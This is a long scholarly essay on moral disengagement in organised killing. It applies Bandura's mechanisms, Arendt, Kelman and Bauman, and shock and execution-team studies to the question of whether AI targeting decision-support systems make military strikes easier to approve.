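# Moral disengagement in bureaucratic and AI-assisted killing

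## Bandura's eight mechanisms and the steps by which a strike is approved

Moral disengagement is the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people who hold ordinary moral standards do serious harm without condemning themselves. Bandura described it in a 1986 book on social cognitive theory, his general account of how people regulate their own behaviour. Over the next three decades he applied it to terrorism, executions, the tobacco trade and war.

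Killing by an organisation is an obvious place to look for moral disengagement because so many people share the work. One person finds the target, another chooses the bomb, someone else estimates who will die beside the target, and an officer who has met none of them approves the strike. Armed forces now also use targeting decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve. To judge whether and how a recommendation from such a system makes a killing easier to approve, we need to know which psychological mechanisms exist and whose decisions each could affect.

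### How self-condemnation switches off

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, starts with how people normally restrain themselves. As they grow up, they adopt standards of right and wrong. They monitor their own conduct, judge it against those standards and the circumstances, and feel self-respect when it meets the standards or self-condemnation when it doesn't. Because they anticipate these feelings, they usually avoid acts they would condemn themselves for.

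But the reaction has to be activated. People can hold the standard and still keep the reaction inactive for some acts, while it works normally for others. On Bandura's account, military training turns civilians into fighters by changing how they see the morality of killing, without changing their personalities, aggressive drives or morals.

Two people with the same moral standards can behave very differently in the same situation. Bandura illustrates this with My Lai, the Vietnamese village where an American platoon massacred 500 women, children and elderly men. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who arrived during the killing, saw a terrified woman with a baby in her arms. He put his aircraft in the line of fire, ordered his gunner to shoot the approaching Americans if they tried to harm the villagers, and worked with other crews to fly out about a dozen survivors. The story fits Bandura's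 theory but doesn't prove it, because Thompson may have had better standards than the platoon.

Bandura counts eight mechanisms and places them at four points: the act, the agent, the outcome and the victim.

Three of the eight mechanisms change how the act looks. *Moral justification* means presenting a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, as when soldiers believe a bombing campaign preserves world peace. *Euphemistic labelling* means naming a harmful act in words that hide the harm. Bandura's example is calling a bombing mission "servicing the target". *Advantageous comparison* means making an act look mild by comparing it with something worse, as defenders of the Vietnam War did when they compared the destruction with Communist enslavement. Such comparisons usually rest on two forecasts, that peaceful means would fail and that the violence will prevent more suffering than it causes.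 Bandura distrusts both, partly because people who already prefer violence tend to judge the threat to be graver.

Two of the mechanisms concern the agent's responsibility. *Displacement of responsibility* means treating an authority as the one who decided, as soldiers do when they say they only followed orders. Whether a machine can serve as that authority is an empirical question. *Diffusion of responsibility* means spreading an act over so many people or steps that nobody feels responsible for it. A bombing campaign does this when it divides the work into jobs that each look harmless.

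Bandura argues that people who displace responsibility don't become careless. He separates duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and thinks the ideal functionary has a strong sense of duty but no sense of accountability for those effects. Careful, conscientious work by targeting staff is therefore no sign that moral control is operating. Superiors seldom accept the blame openly, and they arrange to stay uninformed. During the Iran-Contra affair, for example, an American secretary of state told an adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know."

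*Distortion of consequences*, the only one of the eight mechanisms that operates on the outcome of an act, means ignoring, minimising or disputing the harm done. This is easy for a crew that releases a bomb from too far away to see anyone on the ground. Bandura argues that disengagement is easiest for the intermediaries in a chain of command, who neither make the decision nor carry it out and face the harm. Much of the staff in a targeting headquarters are intermediaries of this kind.

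Two of the mechanisms concern the victim. *Dehumanization* means denying victims human qualities by likening them to animals or treating them as objects or data. American soldiers in Vietnam, for example, called the Vietnamese "gooks". *Attribution of blame* means holding the victims or the circumstances responsible for the harm, as when a commander says the enemy left him no choice.

The mechanisms rarely operate alone. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) describes Frank Terpil, an American who sold weapons and torture equipment to dictators. Terpil called his firm Intercontinental Technology, avoided learning what buyers did with the goods, and compared himself with the employees of Dow Chemical, who had made napalm. He also depended on manufacturers, shippers, licensing officials and bankers, each doing a respectable job. Bandura argues that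 displacement and diffusion of responsibility are often built into an organisation before anyone in it uses them to justify their own actions.

### The double function

In *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, an article about drones, Bandura (2017) makes a stronger claim for justification, euphemism and comparison than for the other five mechanisms: "They engage morality in the harmful mission but disengage morality in its execution." An officer who thinks "I was told to" feels less guilt, while one who thinks "this strike will save a convoy" may feel proud and work hard to get better at the job. Bandura had already called these three the most powerful set of mechanisms in the 1999 paper.

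If he is right, a machine's recommendation could lower its users' guilt by giving them an excuse. Following it could instead seem morally good to them, if they believe that the software makes strikes more accurate and therefore more humane.

This part of the theory is hard to apply because honest moral reasoning looks the same from outside as disengagement. Bandura accepts that nations may defend themselves by force, so some justifications for killing, and some comparisons, must be sound. An officer's justification of a strike is therefore not evidence of disengagement. One would have to show that, without the justification, the officer would have objected to the strike by their own standards.

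### From nomination to assessment

Two rules of the law of war apply at every step. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It allows some strikes that the attacker knows will kill civilians, and it sets no numerical limit on those deaths. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the law covers every use of AI in war.

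The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is American doctrine on targeting. Its six-phase cycle is still current, as the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) assigns duties by the same phases. Other armed forces divide the cycle differently, but the jobs are much alike. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe AI tools in use, on offer or under discussion for most of the steps.

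| Step | Who does it | Where software enters |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Analysts and targeting specialists open an electronic folder on a person, place or unit and put it forward | Correlates data about people and places; nominates and ranks candidates |
| Vetting | Intelligence agencies check the identification, if the commander asks; a board then validates the target against orders and law | Filters and flags information about the candidate |
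| Choice of weapon | "Weaponeers" match a munition to the target | Models predict damage; one company advertises a chatbot that helps choose munitions |
| Casualty estimate | Trained and certified staff | Could refine estimates, for example by mapping critical infrastructure |
| Legal advice | A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate | Supplies facts on which the lawyer relies |
| Approval | The joint force commander or a delegate | Compares and recommends courses of action |
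| Attack | Aircrew or another unit | Tracks the target; indicates which weapons are available |
| Assessment | Analysts, often from video | Helps to estimate damage |

Vetting a target is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies, and reserve it for targets at high risk of mistaken identity or with a possible civilian use. They add that the agencies' answers don't change the commander's authority and are not meant "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". In Bandura's terms, this is a written rule against diffusion of responsibility, though it can't determine who feels responsible.

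The lawyer only advises. In planned operations, the commander reviews a ranked list of targets that merges nominations from several commands, and can approve, reject or change it. The casualty estimate informs that decision, but the doctrine forbids anyone to authorise a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". When the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the region, staff refer the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

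The process is shorter for targets that appear without warning. Staff find, fix and track the target, then validate it, choose a weapon and estimate the harm, often doing several steps at once. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of the sequence by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

The military already used software for targeting in 2018, when the Joint Chiefs called targeting automation "decision support technology", noted that no single tool automated the whole process, and warned of the temptation to rely on automation for expertise. One change since then is consolidation. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, one platform, the Maven Smart System, has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. When people at successive steps check a target against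 the same platform's data, a mistake made at nomination may look confirmed by the time it reaches the commander.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, whereas a decision-support system only makes recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun illustrate the difference with the example of a civilian misidentified as a combatant. An autonomous weapon that makes this error attacks unless something prevents it, while the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore centre on limits that people set beforehand, such as permitted target types, area and duration, along with a means of stopping the weapon. Safeguards for decision support depend on whether the user can challenge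 or disregard the output.

The line between decision support and autonomous weapons can blur. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over one's own judgement, can also make decision support nearly autonomous over time, as the human comes to do little more than pass recommendations along.

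Public alarm has mostly been about autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the United Nations and the Red Cross saw the world as "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans. So far, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have generally used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under supervision, although those limits are loosening. AI decision support is already used in current wars, and the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) places it before the use of force, in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks. Moral disengagement has the most opportunity to occur at this stage, because a person still has to approve a particular strike.

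### One file through eight pairs of hands

In an invented case, an analyst opens a folder on a house at the edge of a market town. Phone records and aerial video suggest that a man assembles rockets on the ground floor, below the rooms where his brother's family lives.

The analyst gives the man an alphanumeric identifier and describes what he does for the enemy, because doctrine defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy. A subtle form of dehumanization could begin here if the staff start treating the man as a record rather than a person, but it doesn't have to. The identifier also helps the staff avoid confusing him with another man of the same name.

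An agency reviewer checks the identification and returns the folder. Diffusion of responsibility is the obvious risk here, because the analyst counts on the reviewer to catch errors and the reviewer counts on the validation board. Even if nobody asked for vetting, people later in the process may assume that it happened.

The weaponeer selects a small bomb that should spare the neighbours, and calls it a "solution" that will create the "desired effect". These terms are euphemisms, even if they also serve other purposes. Advantageous comparison can also play a part, because the small bomb looks merciful next to a large one and the worksheet doesn't include the option of not bombing.

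Next, a specialist estimates that the strike will kill four civilians. This counters distortion of consequences because the file now records the family's expected deaths. But the estimate can also contribute to the distortion if people treat it as just a field to fill in, or if the data omit the cousins who arrived yesterday.

The lawyer advises that the workshop is a military objective and that four deaths would not be excessive. Even if the advice is correct, the commander may take "lawful" to mean "right", or feel that the lawyer has made the decision. Somebody remarks that the man chose to build rockets under his own family, which is attribution of blame. It carries less weight in law than it might with people in the room. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine, civilians whom the enemy uses as shields still count as civilians in the proportionality judgement unless they take a direct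 part in the fighting.

The commander sees the house as line 31 of a list. Rockets killed people last week, and stopping them is a worthy purpose, which may serve as moral justification or may simply be a good reason for the strike. The pilot has an order and can displace responsibility onto those who gave it. Afterwards an analyst watches the video and records a destroyed building. The video doesn't show what was under the roof, so the analyst may never record the brother's family.

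Suppose the house had first reached the analyst on a ranked list, with a machine's score beside it. The staff could then displace responsibility onto the software or diffuse it across one more contributor, and the score would be another way to reduce the man to data. If they trusted the software to be more precise than they are, they might also find the strike easier to justify morally. The remark about the man's choices and the weaponeer's vocabulary would be just as available as before. Better software could also reduce moral disengagement if it showed the staff the cousins upstairs.

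### Comparing the decision with and without the machine

Testing these guesses requires comparing the same decision with and without a machine recommendation, while keeping the file, the expected deaths, the rules and the time available the same. Comparing a war fought with AI to one fought without it isn't enough on its own, because orders, anger and the enemy's tactics also differ.

What people approve, what they feel, and how many strikes follow are also separate outcomes. An officer might approve the same files as before but feel less troubled. The number of strikes might also rise without any change in the officer. If software increases the number of files from ten to a hundred, an officer who approved eight will now approve eighty, with the same standards and the same unease over each one. Ten times as many people may then die without any additional moral disengagement.

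Bandura describes disengagement as progressive. People begin with harms they can tolerate with some discomfort, the discomfort fades with repetition, and they become able to do worse things. A larger supply of files could therefore weaken reviewers' discomfort over time, even if a single recommendation does not. An experiment with one decision per participant would miss this effect.

Field evidence tends to concern the strikes and their results. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. That counts against the promise that AI would make strikes less harmful to civilians, but it doesn't show whether the officers involved approved targets more readily than they would have without the software, or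 felt differently about them.

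## 1961 to 1989: how officials who organised killing were explained

Scholars argued about whether organisations make people readier to kill long before armed forces had targeting software. Much of that argument goes back to the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who ran the deportation of Jews from much of Europe to the death camps. Israeli agents captured him in Argentina in 1960, and a court in Jerusalem tried him in 1961 and sentenced him to death. His lawyer argued that Eichmann had done the kind of thing for which people are decorated if their side wins and hanged if it loses.

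Later writers on bureaucratic killing draw mostly on the explanations of Hannah Arendt, Herbert Kelman and Zygmunt Bauman. All three assume that most people who organised or carried out mass killings were neither sadists nor driven by hatred. They disagree about what overcame these people's ordinary revulsion at killing.

### Arendt: a conscience that worked in reverse

Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, covered Eichmann's trial for *The New Yorker*. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she described a man who showed no guilt for what he had done and no hatred of the people trying him. She called this "the banality of evil". The Hannah Arendt Center's *Arendt's Eichmann* (2019) takes the phrase to mean that evil need not be extraordinary. Arendt didn't mean that the crimes were trivial, and she agreed that Eichmann should hang.

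Arendt thought Eichmann wanted a career and an organisation to belong to, and that when Germany lost the war he dreaded "a leaderless and difficult individual life". He struggled with the German language and relied on stock phrases, from which she concluded that he could not think from anyone else's point of view. Someone can be thoughtless in this sense and still be good at his job. The law in civilised countries assumes that conscience tells people not to kill, but Hitler's state, as Arendt put it, demanded that conscience tell them to kill. A man who always obeyed and never thought could therefore organise mass murder and believe he was doing right.

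Her best evidence for the last step is that Eichmann was apologetic about having rescued Jews. He had made exceptions for a half-Jewish cousin and for a Jewish couple from Vienna, and had confessed this to his superiors at the time.

The claim that Eichmann's conscience told him to deport people doesn't fit Bandura's theory well, because in that theory disengaged people still hold the standard they break. If the claim is true, Eichmann had nothing to disengage, and no reminder of his own values would have stopped him.

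Arendt's account of language is closer to Bandura's. The Nazi administration had *Sprachregelungen*, or "language rules", which prescribed words for killing in official correspondence, such as "final solution", "evacuation" and "special treatment". Deportation to the Theresienstadt ghetto was a "change of residence". The term "language rule" was itself a code name for what ordinary people would call a lie. Only the "bearers of secrets" could speak plainly, and only among themselves. Arendt thought that officials who used the code knew what was happening, but that the words kept them from connecting it with what they had always understood as murder.

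Bandura would call terms such as "special treatment" euphemistic labelling, but he mostly describes euphemism as a way to make an act look respectable. Arendt adds that an organisation can make euphemism compulsory and use it to coordinate its work. A clerk who types "special treatment" because the rules require it may have no guilty conscience to ease, and the next office receives a document in which nothing looks wrong.

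She also describes a trick that is not among Bandura's mechanisms. Himmler, the head of the SS, encouraged his men to turn their pity on themselves, so that they thought about the terrible things duty made them watch instead of the terrible things they did. On this view, the men still felt distress, but for themselves rather than their victims. An officer who finds a strike painful to approve may therefore be no closer to refusing it.

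### Kelman and Hamilton: why restraints fail

Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, proposed three processes in a 1973 article, soon after Stanley Milgram's experiments showed ordinary people obeying orders to give a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks. He developed the idea with V. Lee Hamilton. In *The My Lai Massacre*, the opening chapter of their book on crimes of obedience, Kelman and Hamilton (1989) find that sadism, national character and hatred are each inadequate explanations for massacres. They accept that soldiers at My Lai were enraged, but they think the rage mostly followed from the killing, as a way for the killers to explain to themselves what they were doing. So they ask what weakens people's restraints against killing, rather than what drives people to kill.

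*Authorization* defines a situation so that the individual has no moral choice to make. It doesn't require a clear order, and at My Lai there seem to have been no written orders. The colonel in charge told his officers that the civilians would be at the market by seven in the morning, and didn't say what to do with any who weren't. The company commander passed this on at the end of a funeral for a sergeant killed by a booby trap. The army measured success by the "body count", and commonly counted any Vietnamese its soldiers killed as Viet Cong. By nightfall it was reporting 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons.

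Of Bandura's mechanisms, displacement of responsibility is the closest to authorisation. In his theory, displacement excuses an act, whereas authorisation can prevent people from seeing that they have a decision to make. Kelman and Hamilton also show that a policy or a performance measure can authorise killing when no superior has explicitly done so. In a national survey a few weeks after the trial of William Calley, the lieutenant who led much of the killing at My Lai, a sizeable group of Americans denied that a soldier in his position was responsible and disapproved of his conviction.

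*Routinization* means organising the work so that moral questions do not arise. It has no exact counterpart among the eight mechanisms, although Bandura credits Kelman's analysis in his account of divided labour. There are fewer decisions to make, and people attend to the details of the job instead of its meaning. Someone who might have stayed out because the act looked criminal will, once involved, try to justify it because of the same worry. The most useful addition is that when each unit processes its papers and passes them on, every other unit takes this as a sign that the enterprise is normal and legitimate. In the invented case of the house at the edge of the market town, the weaponeer could find the reviewer's signature reassuring even if he never thought of blaming the reviewer.

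Kelman and Hamilton describe *dehumanization* more exactly than Bandura does. They hold that people see others as fully human when they grant them identity, as distinct people with lives of their own, and community, as members of a network of people who care for one another. Victims can lose both without anyone calling them animals. Calley testified that he hadn't thought about men, women and children, because "they were all classified the same". Officials at a distance come to see victims as bodies to count and enter in reports, and their own promotions may depend on those reports.

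Calley's men responded differently to orders. One private, Paul Meadlo, fired into a group of villagers while crying. Another, James Dursi, stood beside him and refused to shoot. Ronald Grzesik refused an order to "finish them off". These men had the same lieutenant and the same enemy, so the theory's factors of authorization, routine and contempt for the Vietnamese can't fully explain who killed. Kelman and Hamilton attribute part of the difference to how people relate to authority: some obey because they follow rules or identify with their role, while others judge orders by their values. Meadlo's case is also a problem for Bandura's theory, because he obeyed while apparently condemning himself. Obedience alone is therefore not evidence of moral disengagement.

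### Bauman: administration without a moral question

Bauman, a Polish-born sociologist who taught in England, made the strongest claim for structural causes. In *Sociology after the Holocaust*, Bauman (1989) argues that most perpetrators were normal people, citing an estimate that no more than 10 per cent of the SS were clinically abnormal. He argues that the institutions they worked in were also normal, that killing on such a scale needed those institutions, and that no rule of efficient administration made it improper. He concludes that modern civilisation was a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust.

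Bauman even traces the decision to exterminate the Jews to office routine. Following the "functionalist" school of historians, he holds that Hitler demanded a Germany free of Jews without saying how. Officials tried emigration, then a reserve around Nisko in Poland, then a plan to ship Jews to Madagascar, on which Eichmann spent a year. Each plan failed while conquest brought more Jews under German rule. In October 1941 Himmler stopped emigration, and extermination became the chosen solution. The chronology is awkward for Bauman because by then German units had already been shooting Jews, including women and children, in the occupied Soviet Union for months. Ideology explains those shootings better than a failed shipping plan does.

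Bauman's account of how officials kept working is more convincing. Most of them wrote memoranda, drew up plans and talked on the telephone. The person who wanted an act done never experienced it, and the person who carried it out felt like someone else's instrument. Bandura would call this diffusion and displacement of responsibility. But Bandura describes people who prevent their own self-condemnation, whereas Bauman thinks many officials had none to prevent, because they saw no moral problem in their own tasks. Asking such an official to take responsibility would do little good until he was shown what his work led to.

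Distance from effects corresponds to Bandura's distortion of consequences. Bauman's evidence is the change from shooting to gas chambers. The mobile killing squads shot people at close range, and their superiors worried about the effect on the men's morale. The superiors set out to protect the men from their own reactions by finding techniques that would hide the victims from them. They eventually adopted gas chambers, where a man emptied a container of chemicals through an opening in the roof.

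In Bauman's third element, success at the task replaces moral judgement. He draws on the sociologist Max Weber's idea that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out an order he disagrees with as conscientiously as if he agreed, which makes discipline a virtue in itself. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded a mobile killing squad, declined at Nuremberg to say whether his orders had been moral, because he had surrendered his conscience to being a soldier. Later in the book Bauman calls the resulting attitude technical responsibility, meaning that the official asks whether he has done the job well and stops asking what the job is for. This resembles moral justification, but Bandura's justifications require some belief in the cause, whereas an official can take pride in running trains on time without caring where they go.

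### The evidence for conviction

The historians who answered Arendt mostly disputed the premise she shares with the other two. David Cesarani, in *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), described an able and ambitious organiser who had no exceptional hatred of Jews when he joined the Nazis but learned it in their service. Bettina Stangneth, in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), drew on the papers he left in Argentina and recordings of his 1957 conversations there with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Among sympathisers, Eichmann said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews. Stangneth concluded that he was playing a role when he appeared as a dull functionary in the Jerusalem courtroom.

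Eichmann may have exaggerated his zeal when speaking to old Nazis in Argentina, just as he hid it from his judges in Jerusalem. But his life depended on what he said only in Jerusalem, and his conduct fits what he said in Argentina better. In Hungary in 1944, he kept trying to deport Jews after Himmler had turned against the deportations. Arendt knew this and thought he was following his conscience, since Hitler's will was the law and Himmler was defying it. Her explanation is possible, but it makes an obedient official almost impossible to distinguish from a fanatic.

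Arendt's reliance on courtroom impressions was a weakness. *The Banality of Evil* (2014) quotes a letter she wrote during the trial, in which she decided from looking at some of the Jerusalem police that they "would obey any order". Her account of the language rules doesn't depend on such impressions, because the coded documents exist regardless of what Eichmann believed.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a problem for Bauman's argument. It follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942, at Józefów in Poland, they shot some 1,500 Jews one by one at close range. Their commander, in tears, had first offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to shoot eventually got out of it. The rest killed without distance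 or division of labour to hide the result.

Distance isn't necessary for mass killing, but it made the killing easier. For later operations the commanders left much of the shooting to auxiliaries and had the battalion round people up and guard the trains, which the men found far less disturbing. Browning emphasised conformity, deference to authority and the wish not to leave the dirty work to comrades, and did not conclude that conviction was the main cause. Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and concluded that the men killed willingly because they hated Jews. Bandura cites Goldhagen with approval, and fits the finding into his theory by arguing that hatred in a culture lowers the threshold for disengagement.

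In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), the social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher moved the argument beyond the Holocaust. They hold that people harm others on an authority's behalf when they identify with it and believe its cause is right. They expect such followers to use initiative, which people who merely obey have no reason to do. In 1942, while deportations were under way, German officials issued decrees forbidding Jews to keep pets or use "Aryan" barbers, apparently without orders from above. Bauman takes these decrees as proof that a bureaucracy keeps producing measures once its posts exist. The decrees could equally be the work of officials who believed in what they were doing.

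In *The Holocaust and the Trial of Modernity*, Menschenfreund (2010) objects more broadly to treating the Final Solution as a by-product of Western rationality. The Rwandan genocide supports part of this objection. Littman and Paluck describe how Hutu killed 800,000 of their Tutsi neighbours in 100 days, without anything like the German apparatus. Bauman had conceded that massacres can happen without modern bureaucracy. Kelman's concept of authorization fits Rwanda better, because local officials and radio broadcasts urged people to kill.

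### What each side predicts

If conviction drives the killing, staff who believe in a campaign will approve its strikes about as readily without a long approval chain or software. If structure drives it, the same staff should approve fewer strikes once they can see the people they would kill, or once one named person has to answer for the decision. Antal (2026), a chaplain who works with American veterans, relies on the structural view in *Conceptualizing moral health for military moral injury care*. He cites Neta Crawford's judgement that systemic atrocities are unlikely to end until people address the collective features that produce them.

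Several structural theorists include conviction in their explanations. In *The policy context of torture*, written after the Abu Ghraib prison scandal, Kelman (2005) cites the torturer's belief in a "transcendent mission" to protect the state, as well as authorization. He says even eager torturers commit crimes of obedience if they have good reason to think their superiors approve. Bandura likewise describes the good functionary's sense of duty as "rooted in ideology". These additions make the theories more realistic but harder to refute, since both zealous and reluctant killers now fit them.

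Officials' convictions can also change while their organisation stays the same. Arendt describes how, in 1943, the Danes openly refused to help deport their Jews, most of whom escaped to Sweden. German officials who had been stationed in Denmark for years began to sabotage the orders from Berlin. Arendt thought that meeting open resistance had changed their minds.

In the battalion Browning studied, some men killed eagerly, a minority evaded the shooting, and a larger number did what the unit expected of them. This suggests that a change in structure would mostly affect the last group, because an excuse would make little difference to eager killers or determined refusers. If the same is true of a targeting staff, a machine's recommendation would most influence officers who are unsure about a strike, and an average over the whole staff could hide this effect.

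## 1975 to 2018: tests of moral disengagement, from a shock experiment to execution teams

Historians will probably go on disagreeing about how much the men's beliefs and their organisation each mattered in the shootings at Józefów, because nobody can rerun the events with one condition changed. Psychologists can run controlled experiments, but only on harms much milder than killing. Bandura and two colleagues ran one with electric shocks in 1975. Thirty years later, he and others questioned prison staff who carry out executions as part of their job.

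### The 1975 shock experiment

Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had students in teams of three supervise students from another college who were solving problems. Ten times, when the problem solvers did badly, each supervisor punished them with an electric shock, choosing from ten strengths. The shocks never reached anyone, but the supervisors didn't know that.

The experimenters varied responsibility by having some supervisors set the punishment personally and others set it as a team. They also varied what the supervisors heard about the problem solvers they would punish. Before the task, the supervisors overheard a conversation through a microphone that the researchers pretended to have left on by accident. According to Webber's *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing* (2014), some heard that the problem solvers were perceptive and understanding, some heard that they were "an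 animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard nothing about their qualities.

Philip Zimbardo gives the approximate shock levels in *The Lucifer Effect* (2007). All the supervisors began at about level 2. Those who had heard no description settled at about 5, and those who had heard praise at about 3. Those who had heard the insult kept increasing the shocks, towards level 8.

Shared responsibility also made supervisors harsher, and Bandura reports that combining it with the insulting description "greatly escalates" the punishment. In their comments, supervisors who were personally responsible for punishing people they had heard praised rarely made excuses, and all of them disapproved of the shocks. Those who punished the "rotten bunch" as a team often defended the shocks, and those who made excuses gave stronger shocks than those who disapproved.

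The researchers also varied whether punishment worked. For some supervisors, shocks consistently led to better answers, and for others they usually led to worse ones. Supervisors stayed mild towards the praised group even when shocks worked. They escalated steeply towards the insulted group when shocks failed. Bandura thought they took the failure as more proof that these people deserved punishment.

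Because the supervisors heard the description before they gave any shocks, they can't have invented it afterwards as an excuse. But "an animalistic, rotten bunch" contains two insults, and only the first denies anyone's humanity. In *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) re-examined an influential finding that people want harsher punishment for criminals to whom they deny human traits such as refinement and rationality. They reproduced the link over six studies, but concluded that thinking badly of the criminals' character, rather than denying them human traits, predicted punishment. In the 1975 experiment, "rotten" may therefore have had more effect than "animalistic". This objection doesn't apply to the result for shared responsibility, because the teams and the individuals heard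 the same descriptions.

### Distance, orders and people in the middle

Bandura also relies on Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65 per cent of participants obeyed to the end when the victim was in another room and out of hearing, but 30 per cent did when they had to press the victim's hand onto the shock plate. He cites a 1970 study by Harvey Tilker for the finding that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly if they can't see the harm. This suggests that making one person responsible may not be enough, since a commander can accept full responsibility for a strike and never see the family upstairs.

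In another of Milgram's variations, the participant did a minor job while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. This fits Bandura's claim that intermediaries disengage most easily, but later experiments with real shocks make the claim less certain. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), the experimenter told 40 participants to pass on an order for a shock in 30 of 60 trials, and they passed it on in about 25. Twelve participants deliberately disobeyed at least some of the time, ten of them to spare the victim.

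The same participants also acted as commanders who were free to order a shock or not. They ordered about as many shocks through a robot (24.13 out of 60) as through a person (24.34). But the robot only carried out orders, so a commander could hardly claim that it had made the decision. This makes it a poor model of a targeting system that recommends targets.

Giving the order instead of pressing the button also made little difference. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), 35 people took both roles, with a free choice in each. They ordered an average of 31.57 shocks out of 60 and gave 29.23 when they pressed the button themselves, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. Physical distance from the act may matter much less when people aren't under orders, or these participants may have been too close to the victim in both roles for distance to have much effect.

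### The people who carry out executions

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, studied staff at penitentiaries in three Southern American states. They compared the teams that carry out executions with the support teams that comfort the condemned and the victims' families, and with guards who have no part in executions. According to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, the staff rated their agreement with 19 statements, including that the Bible teaches an eye for an eye, that executions are now done in ways that minimise suffering, and that murderers have lost the right to life because of their crimes.

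The executioners scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications for the death penalty, on disavowing personal responsibility, and on dehumanization. The support teams rejected the statements expressing moral disengagement, and the uninvolved guards also rejected them, though less firmly.

Prisons divide the work of an execution into small jobs. Bandura describes a guard who strapped the prisoner's legs to the chair in the gas chamber, for $35 extra each time. The guard called this "baby-sitting" and said he wasn't the executioner, because he had never pulled the trigger. He took part in 126 executions. At first the work didn't bother him at the time, but he would think about it when he got home. Later those thoughts went away, and in the end "it was just another job". Bandura's theory predicts this gradual change, but the account is one man's recollection, and people get used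 to most unpleasant work whether or not it is wrong.

The study of execution teams is the field study closest to the approval of air strikes, because executions are also lawful killing by procedure. A court has authorised the death, written rules govern each step, several people each do a part, and none of them acts in anger or self-defence. Most atrocities that researchers have studied lack these features. The soldiers at My Lai, for example, were breaking the law and were enraged by the end, if not at the start.

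But execution staff know whom they are killing, usually after a trial and years of appeals, and they don't expect to kill the prisoner's relatives as well. They also don't decide that he should die, which makes them more like the aircrew than the commander. The closest counterpart to a commander with a target list is the jury, which hears the evidence and votes for death without touching anyone. Some jurors tell themselves that the appeal judges will make the real decision. A retiring warden told the reporter Sara Rimer that there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws for who would pull the switch, though this was a guess.

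The comparison between the three groups also can't show whether the work caused the executioners' higher scores, because prison staff don't end up in these jobs at random. Someone who already believes that murderers deserve to die is more likely to accept a place on the execution team, and someone with doubts may prefer to comfort the families. To find out whether the work changes staff, researchers would have to question them before their first execution and again after several.

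### Support for war before and after September 2001

Alfred McAlister, Bandura and Steven Owen questioned half of a national sample of Americans about military force before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the other half afterwards. They published the comparison in 2006. The second half scored higher on moral disengagement and was more in favour of using force. In their statistical model, the rise in disengagement accounted for all of the added support for immediate strikes on suspected terrorist sanctuaries and part of the added support for bombing Iraq.

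The timing makes this better evidence than an ordinary poll, because no respondent chose whether to answer before or after the attacks. The results show that the attacks changed how readily people agreed with justifications for force. But the model doesn't show whether agreeing with them led people to support the strikes. Someone who wanted retaliation on 12 September might have accepted any statement that favoured it.

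The statements themselves are a bigger problem. Respondents scored as disengaged for agreeing that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes, which many people who have thought carefully about war believe. An American who had seen nearly 3,000 people killed might have had good reason to think that force would now prevent more suffering than it would have in August. That person has changed their prediction about what force would achieve, but may still hold the same moral standard and be just as willing to apply it.

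### Disengaged, or convinced?

The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer made this objection to the whole theory in a 2018 review of Bandura's book. They note that people hold several moral principles, which sometimes conflict. Most people think lying is wrong but also think one should lie to save a life. Someone who does so still values honesty but has given another principle priority. Dahl and Waltzer add that it's hard to imagine anyone losing self-respect by saying that the Allies were right to invade Normandy in 1944.

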